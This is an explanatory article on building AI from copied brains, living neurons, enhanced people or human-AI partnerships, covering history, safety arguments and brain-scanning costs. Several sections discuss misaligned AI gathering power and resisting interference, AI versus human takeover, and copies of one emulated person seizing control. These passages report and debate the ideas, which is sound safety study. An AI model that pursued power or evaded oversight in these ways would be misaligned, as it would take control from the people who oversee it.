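# Building AI from human brains, living neurons or enhanced people instead of from scratch

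## What does it mean to start from a human or from biology?

Engineers build most artificial intelligence (AI) from scratch. They design an artificial neural network, a very large set of numbers arranged in layers, and a training procedure then adjusts those numbers step by step until the network performs well on its data. This process does not copy a particular brain or use living tissue. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are the main example, though a disputed one because they learn from text that people wrote.

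Some researchers propose starting with something that already thinks, or with living neurons, instead of building AI from scratch. Their proposals follow five routes.

Whole brain emulation would copy one brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a model so exact that it acts as the original would. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings, whereas a simulation only has to match its outputs. Biocomputing uses living neurons in a dish to turn inputs into outputs, with a computer sending them signals and reading their response. Biological enhancement would make people more intelligent, mainly through genetics. A fourth approach joins people to AI systems, either through an implant in the nervous system or by having them work with the AI at a keyboard. The last trains an artificial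 network in the usual way, but to reproduce how people think, using records of their choices or their brain activity.

| Route | What comes from the human | What engineers supply | What exists at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | The wiring and working properties of one brain | Scanners, image analysis, model neurons, computers, a virtual body | Complete wiring maps of a worm and of adult fruit flies; models that reproduce some of their behaviour; no emulated mammal |
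| Biocomputing | Living neurons, often grown from stem cells | Electrodes, life support, a code for signals and feedback | Small cultures that perform simple tasks |
| Biological enhancement | A whole person | Embryo selection and, in prospect, gene editing | Commercial embryo screening; nobody whom it has taken beyond the ordinary human range |
| Joining people to AI | A living person's judgement and, with implants, nerve signals | The AI system and the interface | AI assistants in mass use; implants in small numbers of patients |
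| Models of human thought | Text, recorded choices, brain recordings | The network and its training | Language models; experimental models tuned on human choices or brain data |

"Human" means something different in each row. An emulation would keep a person's memories without any of their cells. Neurons grown in a dish from someone's skin have that person's genes but not their memories. A language model is built from what people wrote down and has no one's genes or memories.

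The table leaves out neuromorphic AI, a neighbouring field that borrows principles from the brain without copying any one brain. Some neuromorphic chips, for example, have parts that switch on only when a signal arrives. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes neuromorphic chips, which contain no living cells, from biocomputing, which depends on them. Staff of the biocomputing company Cortical Labs co-wrote the review.

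### Neurons, wiring maps and cells in a dish

A neuron, or nerve cell, gathers signals on branching fibres. If the signals add up in the right way, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions where one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. A brain learns through plasticity, which means changes in its synapses and neurons.

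The units of an artificial network are also called neurons, but they do much less. Each one adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. Patel and colleagues describe an attempt to imitate a single pyramidal neuron, a common cell type in the brain's outer layer, with an artificial network. The network needed five to eight hidden layers, but one was enough when the researchers removed the effects of one kind of receptor from the cell. Artificial networks also learn differently. In most of them, an algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts them all, and the weights usually stay fixed after training.

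A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. In 2024 a consortium of laboratories published one for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 the Janelia research campus in the United States, Google and their partners followed with the brain and nerve cord of a male, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, present in pictures. Such a map has a limit that matters for everything built on it. It shows how a nervous system is organised and leaves open how it operates, as 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, points out in a news report on the fly maps. The gap is easy to miss. Within days of the September release, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault went through the demonstrations whose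 code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," wrote Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

The tools of biocomputing are older than the goal of building AI from living neurons. Biologists first kept neurons alive outside the body in the early twentieth century. Electrode arrays, chip surfaces that stimulate neurons and record their electrical activity, date from the 1970s. A method from 2006 turns ordinary adult cells into stem cells, which can develop into other cell types, so biologists can now grow human neurons from a skin sample. Stem cells grown in three dimensions can form a neural organoid, a small cluster of brain cells that reproduces some features of a developing brain. Researchers now also fuse organoids that resemble different brain regions into larger structures called assembloids.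 This research had advanced far enough by November 2025 that scientists met in California to discuss how to supervise it, and the meeting produced the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026).

Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplications, that a machine performs each second. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and simulating a whole mouse brain takes about 100 trillion. A single top-end graphics chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic for the whole brain, but its 288 gigabytes of memory could not hold the model, which needs one to two terabytes.

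### From Turing's child machine to Bostrom's five paths

The mathematician Alan Turing considered starting from a human in the paper that proposed his test of machine intelligence. Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to converse competently would need about a billion binary digits. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from an initial state, an education and other experience, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

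Turing's proposal is modelled on human development but doesn't copy any actual brain, which makes it an ancestor of AI built from scratch. He also foresaw that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is still a problem for the field.

Ten years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) put the person and the computer in one system. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He therefore gave people the goals, the hypotheses and the final judgement, and gave machines the routine work in between. He admitted that he was his only subject. His view of the timing has lasted better. He conceded that machines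 alone would probably dominate in the end, but argued that the partnership was worth building for the interim. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Copying a brain began as speculation. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually taking over from brain cells. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised a technical version in *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), his shorter account, describes a robot surgeon working on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that models it, and lets the patient switch between tissue and program. If the patient notices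 no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and repeats the process a fraction of a millimetre deeper, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec preferred this to genetic engineering, which he thought would produce "a second-rate kind of robot", because an improved human would still be made of protein, with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second.

He also estimated the computing power required. The retina sends the brain about a million results ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each, which comes to a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec used a factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for a human being. The 2025 figure for a mouse is roughly ten times higher. Much of the gap arises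 because Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job, while Zanichelli and colleagues counted the computation needed to simulate every neuron.

Forecasts about brain scanning have been too optimistic. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom consider the first careful analysis of brain emulation. He expected a full analysis of the human brain's wiring within "a few decades". By 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. Human proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

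In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) contrasted artificial intelligence with "intelligence amplification", a distinction that still organises the debate. By amplification he meant everything that makes people themselves more capable, from better networks to direct links between brain and computer. He thought it would be much easier to achieve, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He had also hoped to show that it was safer, but reported that he could not.

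The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these strands together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide, lists his five paths to an intellect far beyond the human: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Living-neuron computers are not listed separately, and the book came out before large language models made it practical to train AI on human thought. Opinion about the paths was already sharply divided when Bostrom and a colleague, Vincent Müller, asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Brain emulation got 46 per cent among people at conferences on general AI and zero among the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

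Bostrom liked the idea of enhancing people first. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that cleverer people might manage the change more competently, although they would probably build superintelligent machines sooner and would not keep up with them.

### The competition in 2026

These authors all wrote when AI built from scratch could do little. By December 2026 the strongest language models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all by an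 unreleased model. AI has also begun to do AI research. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Early in the year, in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advised planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios once AI met either of two conditions, completing software projects of several weeks without help or largely automating more than half of AI research. The Bun rewrite had a human supervisor, so it does not quite meet the first condition. If one company's estimate is a guide, AI was about halfway to the second. Interest in other starting points persists partly because methods for controlling and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

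### Three tests

Building a proposed system may take only more money and better machines, or it may depend on facts about the brain that nobody knows yet. It is much harder to predict when the second kind of obstacle will be overcome. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted a useful practice from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who asked designers of untried technologies to list their untested assumptions, along with experiments that could prove those assumptions wrong. A small working example is better evidence that a proposal is feasible than an argument that nothing forbids a large one.

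A route meant to make the arrival of powerful AI safer has to be ready before or during that arrival, while a tool for studying disease has no such deadline. No one knows when powerful AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s, that some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years, and that the latest large survey of researchers gave a median of 2047. The survey deserves the least weight of the three because its answers date from 2023, before nearly all the progress just described. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away".

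An approach that starts from a human or from biology can lose its claimed advantage on the way to a working product. People might choose to copy a brain because the copy might share human values, or choose living neurons because they use little energy. Bostrom saw this danger in brain emulation. He expected the technology to yield "a distorted human-ish mind" well before it could preserve someone's beliefs and personality. Even before that, he thought, the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI. The laboratory would then have a powerful machine built on lessons from the brain but without any person's values.

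## Why might a human starting point be better than building from scratch?

Bostrom's fear of a powerful machine without any person's values makes sense only if human values are an advantage worth keeping. That is one of four arguments for starting from a human or from biology:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent, and engineers can copy a working system without fully understanding it. Copying a brain would therefore give them general intelligence without their having to invent it.
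2. A brain runs on little energy and learns from few examples, and it owes this to its cells and their organisation. A machine that keeps those cells or that organisation should therefore need less power and less data.
3. People have values that other people can live with, and a mind that begins as a human mind begins with those values. Its makers would therefore not have to work out how to instil them.
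4. The most capable minds end up making the decisions. If people become the most capable minds, people therefore stay in charge.

### Copying instead of inventing

Moravec's example of the robot surgeon relies on the argument from copying, since nobody has to explain how the patient thinks. Vinge used the same reasoning when he judged that improving people would be easier than building a mind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience could make AI safer, describes detailed simulation of the brain and body as a "speculative, brute-force path" to general AI.

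This argument supports brain emulation, and it supports enhancing people or joining them to AI even more directly, since both begin with a person who already thinks. It gives little support to biocomputing, because a dish of neurons has the same kind of cells as a brain but lacks its anatomy and years of experience. People who doubt that brain activity is a kind of computation will not accept the argument as a case for emulation.

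The brain was once the only proof that general intelligence was possible, but language models now do so much of what used to require a person that a copied brain has to offer something besides intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who chairs a conference series on general AI, already thought in 2019 that emulation was a terrible way to develop AI that improves itself, and that engineered AI should do better. He was speaking at a workshop of the Carboncopies Foundation, a group devoted to brain emulation, which *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises. Anna Salamon offered a reason in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part disturbs the rest.

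If researchers could copy a brain without understanding it, their work might also be less likely to speed up dangerous AI. Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, opened the workshop by worrying that emulation research might hasten dangerous AI by revealing how intelligence works. He and Anders Sandberg concluded that it might not help AI research much, because emulation depends more on reproducing what neurons do at a low level than on understanding the brain's algorithms. Salamon was less comfortable because she thought the most likely bottleneck for emulation was computational neuroscience, which researchers need to interpret brain images, and that progress there would also speed up brain-like AI.

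### Little power and few examples

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. A child learns to speak fluently from fewer than a hundred million words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Cortical Labs and others who compute with living neurons emphasize this efficiency. It supports biocomputing more than the other routes, but only measurement can show whether a whole system saves energy when its life support and electronics are included.

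Energy use is an argument against brain emulation, which runs as software rather than on living cells and needs a great deal of hardware to model a brain in detail. An emulation might still learn from few examples if it reproduced the brain's plasticity.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also points out that people cope well with unfamiliar conditions and aren't fooled by the small changes to an image that make an artificial network misread it. That is a reason to train networks on brain recordings. But a cheap, quick-learning and robust machine could still have bad goals, so the case for safety has to rest on the argument from values.

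### Does a human origin bring human values?

An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains why a very capable misaligned system could be catastrophic. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather both and to stop people from interfering. An emulation seems to avoid this problem because it starts with the goals of the person it copies.

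Bostrom gave three reasons for thinking emulation safer than other paths to AI, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* finds a flaw in each. First, people understand other people, so they and an emulation could reason about each other, but they might not be able to follow one that thought much faster. Second, an emulation would inherit human motives, but those include aggression and the desire for power. Third, brute-force scanning needs so much equipment that everyone should see emulation coming, but a crude early version could speed up work on the next. The survey responds to all three flaws that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives. It also reports that a recent workshop rated emulation potentially the most valuable neuroscience approach to AI safety, and the least feasible.

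The claim that an emulation has human values can mean that it starts with them, that it keeps them after its makers copy it, speed it up or enhance it, or that others can trust it with great power. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

A perfect emulation would start with its original's values, but errors in an imperfect one might affect character more than ability. People who lose much of their brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still talk and reason. Yet common antidepressants alter how people respond emotionally, sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with new memories, and lack of sleep changes almost anyone's temper. These changes are chemical and leave most of the brain's wiring intact. An emulation with the right wiring and slightly wrong chemistry could therefore be fluent, clever and unlike the volunteer, as if it were permanently on a drug.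 At the Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study threats to humanity, raised the similar possibility of an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human.

Even a perfect copy of a person would have only that person's values. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, warns that emulations would not be aligned with humanity or with each other, "because humans are not aligned to other humans". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that people's values might not overlap even after reflection. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* summarises his reasoning, which applies a common worry about AI to people. If a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then the ordinary differences between one person's values and another's are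 just as dangerous.

The case for emulation based on values rests on two claims that are in tension. One is that human values are so easy to get wrong that AI built from scratch would probably miss them, and the other is that any decent volunteer's version of them would do. These can both be true if people differ from each other much less than they differ from any trained machine. That is harder to believe now that engineers have trained language models on human writing.

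An emulated human brain would start with human values, but keeping them is harder. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eth's proposal that emulation is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if the people emulated are unusually moral. The review objects that an emulation may be less moral than its original, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would also live through a thousand years for every year its supervisors lived. People's values shift noticeably over a few decades, and nobody knows how they would change over a millennium. Such change need not be a loss, since people usually approve of how their values have developed, but they judge that development by the values they have come to hold.

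Salamon described a remedy for this drift: whoever runs an emulation can save a copy at a good moment and restore it whenever the emulation begins to feel differently. She pointed out that "Big Brother" could use the same method to hold someone's goals in place. She was more worried about enhancement, because once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". Competition would encourage the editing. Tallinn asked what would happen if sacrificing part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. A company that kept its emulations recognisably human might then lose to one that did not.

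### Can anyone be trusted with that much power?

Even absolute rulers have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and all such rulers have eventually died. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on research directions, argues that obedient AI would weaken the first limit by replacing the people that those in power depend on. Copying would weaken both, because an emulated ruler could staff an army or a ministry with copies of itself and need never grow old. Salamon warned that a "clan" of copies of one person could take over through economic competition or hacking. Koene raised the same danger when he asked whether emulation would let humanity keep pace with AI or make a single bad actor all-powerful.

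In an interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi presents the views of Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who doubts that checks and balances which evolved at human speed will still work with vast, fast AI workforces. A workforce of copied people would pose the same problem.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* recommends screening people for traits such as sadism and psychopathy before emulating their brains, especially the first few people, because they would shape what followed. It raises the same concern about genetically enhanced people, who would probably be over-represented in positions of influence. But no good test exists. Most current tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever person can beat by lying, and the most dangerous people have enough self-control to stay out of clinics and prisons. If scientists did develop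 a reliable test, a government could misuse it to label its opponents psychopaths.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) suggests emulating a whole team of AI safety researchers in case one behaves badly. This would help as long as no member of the team could copy itself faster than the others. It also depends on safety researchers being the ones who choose whom to emulate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that the most powerful AI will come from states that want more influence abroad and will demand systems that serve their own interests. If such states paid for the brain scanners, they would probably also choose whose brains to scan.

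Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma for AI built from scratch. A misaligned system might take over, while an aligned one would give its operators the means to do so, and "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power". They think that some methods could reduce one risk without raising the other, but that many current alignment techniques probably make misuse easier. Emulation faces the same dilemma, because misuse normally takes an ambitious person and an obedient machine, and the emulation of an ambitious person would fill both roles.

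Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that the average AI system will probably behave better than the average person. Evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas developers can reward an AI system for honesty and kindness and can watch it far more closely. But neither the average person nor the average AI system would seize the world. A human who did so would probably be ruthless, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic, while an AI system that did so would be one whose training had failed, and its values could be stranger than any human's. On balance, the paper tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

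*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is a rough note by its own account, and its evidence is mostly the good behaviour of models in early 2025. It concedes that later models may learn largely from automated tasks, where training rewards getting the job done more than being kind. In the online discussion of the note, a commenter who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that several people had considered the question and judged human takeover probably better. Neither side has a precedent to draw on, since no AI has taken over and no tyrant in history could copy themselves.

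Developers can also examine a language model more fully than anyone can examine a person. They can record every number inside it while it answers, test it in thousands of invented situations, and retrain it if it fails, although they still struggle to interpret the numbers. An emulation would be software too, and Salamon imagined restarting one repeatedly from the same point and testing it each time before giving it a carefully limited role. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an imaginary company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company then secretly places her in virtual situations that set her deepest values against humanity's interests. If Emma is conscious, the company is deceiving a person and giving her a grievance by the way it tests whether she is trustworthy.

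Defenders of emulation reply that familiar failings are easier to plan for than unfamiliar ones. Constitutions, for example, divide power because their drafters expected officials to abuse it. Salamon called emulations "relatively known quantities" and argued that people could therefore prepare many of the safeguards before the technology arrived. People also have practice judging each other. *Reasons not to trust AI* points out that human trust depends on subtle cues, such as nervousness in someone who is lying, which an AI system might not show. *Would more dangerous AI be safer* argues that today's models are so helpful that people may hand over responsibility too readily. Human ambition at least gives more warning than Sandberg's worst case, an AI that works reasonably well until some turning point and becomes dangerous only when it is too late to act.

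The reply is persuasive for an emulation that stays close to an ordinary person. A single, unedited emulation running at normal speed would be familiar, but only about as useful as the person it came from. To make it more useful, its makers would have to add copies, speed or enhancements, and each addition would make our experience of living among humans a poorer guide to its behavior.

### Improving people so that people stay in charge

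The fourth argument does not depend on any machine having good values. Koene's hope of keeping pace with AI relies on this argument, as does the current campaign to make people more intelligent. Bostrom's case for enhancing people first is a more modest version of it. The argument supports biological enhancement and joining people to AI, as well as emulation for anyone who counts an emulation as a person.

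Salamon gave an example of how extra capability could help. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make AI safe. This would require abundant hardware and emulations that stay loyal to the task throughout. Emulation would also have to arrive before AI built from scratch, which looks unlikely.

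Tallinn doubted that people could keep up at all. He said little could have been done to help horses stay competitive with cars. The comparison is a little unfair to Koene, since people, unlike horses, can decide what to build and when. But it does show that Koene's argument depends on being able to keep improving people for as long as machines can be improved.

Existing institutions rarely put their cleverest members in charge, either. Goertzel complained at the workshop that AI was run by whichever corporate and military leaders had happened to take over, with no selection for wisdom. He wanted more democratic control, but Wiley, in his summary, doubted that majorities would treat minorities fairly. Enhancement would not settle their disagreement, because it would go first to particular people, who might use it to stay ahead of everyone else. Perhaps nobody will end up in control. *It's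 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes among the ways AI could turn out badly a "hot mess", in which many small failures add up to a disaster with no single cause. Cleverer people might notice more of those failures, but they would still have to persuade everyone else to act on them.

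## What would it take to copy a human brain into software?

Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference between a simulation and an emulation using the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model, a simulation, might imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a friend, but if the friend asks about a childhood holiday that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever memory the writer has of the holiday, so it could recall the holiday or report that it had forgotten. Better training can't turn the diary model into an emulation, because many different brains could have produced the same diary.

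Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, meaning everything relevant about its neurons and synapses. A rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output O, such as speech or movement:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation has its own state and its own rules, and it succeeds if its outputs stay close to the brain's when both start from similar states and receive the same input. It is an emulation only if its rule for moving from one state to the next is the same as the brain's, apart from how the states are labelled. Taken literally, this definition would exclude every model of a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start can grow until model and brain do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom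 therefore suggest a softer standard, that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's internal noise. Brains work despite a good deal of this noise, so such a copy would behave as the original might have done.

The definition leaves open how much detail the state has to include. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, set a minimum. The model must:

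- include nearly all of the brain's neurons (95 per cent in the web edition, 90 per cent in the longer text);
- follow an accurate map of their synapses;
- distinguish between types of cell;
- represent each neuron at least as a single point that fires spikes;
- run on the timescale of those spikes.

A model can meet all five conditions and still be inaccurate. It can also be unable to learn, because plasticity isn't one of the conditions. Sandberg and Bostrom are stricter. Their "species generic" emulation must have the full human range of behaviour and learning, and their "individual" emulation must also keep most of one person's memories and skills. Copying a brain to get a particular person's values requires an individual emulation.

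### Preserving and imaging the tissue

The scanning methods that could capture enough detail all destroy the brain, which makes consent a serious problem. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain at the time of death to preserve its structure. They then remove it and cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, which is harder with bigger brains.

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, a microscope has to record a voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, every 10 to 20 nanometres. At 20 nanometres, a scan of a whole human brain would contain about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels. A map of the Earth's entire surface with one pixel per square millimetre would have about three times as many pixels.

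Ordinary light microscopes blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Electron microscopes, which use beams of electrons instead of light, easily resolve a synapse. Some laboratories cut brain tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Others image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. A computer then aligns the pictures and stacks them into a volume. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 and record up to 3.6 billion voxels (3D pixels) per second in short bursts, but changing samples and other interruptions reduce the average to 100–200 million. An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million.

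These speeds allow a rough estimate of how long a whole brain would take. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. At 200 million voxels per second, one microscope would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, so twenty microscopes would need four years. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times as large:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

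Scanning a whole human brain in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes running day and night, which would cost roughly $10 billion to $190 billion to buy. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000 microscopes for the same ten years. Nobody has yet scanned even a whole mouse brain this way.

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a standard light microscope can distinguish details that were too close together. A laboratory embeds a thin section in a gel, loosens the tissue chemically and adds water. The gel swells and spreads the parts of each cell apart, usually to between 4 and 16 times their original spacing in every direction. LICONN, a method from 2025, expands tissue about sixteenfold and resolves 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, which is enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex.

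With an ordinary laboratory microscope, LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. ExA-SPIM, a system designed for speed, records about 56 times as many voxels per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's detail, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At ExA-SPIM's prices, they would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. That is far less than electron microscopy would cost, but nobody has expanded anything close to a whole human brain, and uneven swelling could distort the map.

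The raw images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes, depending on how many bytes each voxel takes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and the world's digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Existing software can compress electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the total to between 8 and 22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), which a few of the largest data centres could hold.

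### Tracing the neurons

Software next works out which voxels belong to which neuron. At 20 nanometres per image, a one-millimetre axon runs through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can break the axon in two or join it to a neighbour. Missing or badly aligned sections cause many of these mistakes. People then have to find and correct the mistakes, which is called proofreading.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen steeply, from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more intricate than those of zebrafish larvae. Proofreading only the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 for workers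 paid $10 an hour.

Better software could change this quickly. In 2025 Januszewski and colleagues reported that their AI system PATHFINDER let proofreaders work 84 times faster on high-quality images. If human neurons took as long to proofread as mouse neurons and the full speedup carried over, proofreading would cost about $5 per neuron and $400 billion per brain. Of the estimates for copying a brain, this one is the most likely to look far too high in a few years, because AI has kept improving at reading images.

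Protein barcoding would make errors matter less. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into living neurons, and each neuron makes its own random combination. After death, technicians stain the tissue for one marker after another. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. The research organisation E11 Bio used 18 markers in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single-colour stain.

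Eighteen markers, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ or about 262,000 combinations, or barcodes. Twenty-five would give 33.5 million, but about 2,400 neurons in a human brain would still share each one. Most of those neurons would be far apart, and confusion is most likely between neurons that share a barcode and are connected by a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that there would be about 10 million such neurons, or one or two in every ten thousand. Getting the markers into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for this reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells when researchers inject it into the bloodstream, and a human volunteer would have to undergo this genetic treatment while alive.

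### Adding the chemistry

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but seldom reveal which chemical messenger it releases, which receptors detect that messenger, or which ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) lie in the surrounding membrane. These chemical details determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Shape does give some clues to that strength. Researchers who measured synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex and then imaged the same tissue found that larger synapses were reliably stronger.

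Expansion microscopy is more informative because technicians can stain the swollen tissue for particular proteins, and they have distinguished more than 20 in one sample. LICONN also shows gap junctions, direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes usually miss. But some signals travel outside the wiring. The mouse brain contains between 500 and 850 peptides, small protein-like molecules, and about half are of the type that neurons use to influence one another. Existing sensors can follow only 12 to 15 of the brain's slower chemical signals in living tissue.

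Nobody knows how much of this chemistry an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some level of detail the finer workings stop mattering, which they call scale separation. Software that emulates an old computer relies on this, copying what the machine did with its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its transistors. If brains have no such level, emulation won't work. Microscopic events can have large effects in a brain, since stimulating a single neuron is sometimes enough to change an animal's decision. At a workshop in 2007, most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled thought the detail a model needs lies somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of small molecules inside them. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected that early emulations would have to track the states or positions of protein complexes.

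### Choosing the equations

A map of cells and molecules doesn't do anything until someone adds equations that describe how its parts behave. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produces spikes. It treats the cell as a leaky container of electric charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I(t)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and I is the current arriving from other neurons. R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value. For example, a neuron might rest at −70 millivolts, fire at −50, and have a τ of 20 milliseconds. A steady current that raises its voltage by only 15 millivolts never makes it fire. A current twice as strong brings it to the threshold in about 22 milliseconds, and if the voltage then resets to −70, the neuron fires about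 45 times a second.

This model needs as few as 4 to 40 calculations per millisecond, but it leaves out the ion channels that produce real spikes. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described those channels with equations based on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Their model tracks the sodium and potassium currents separately and reproduces the shape of each spike, but it needs several hundred to more than a thousand calculations per millisecond.

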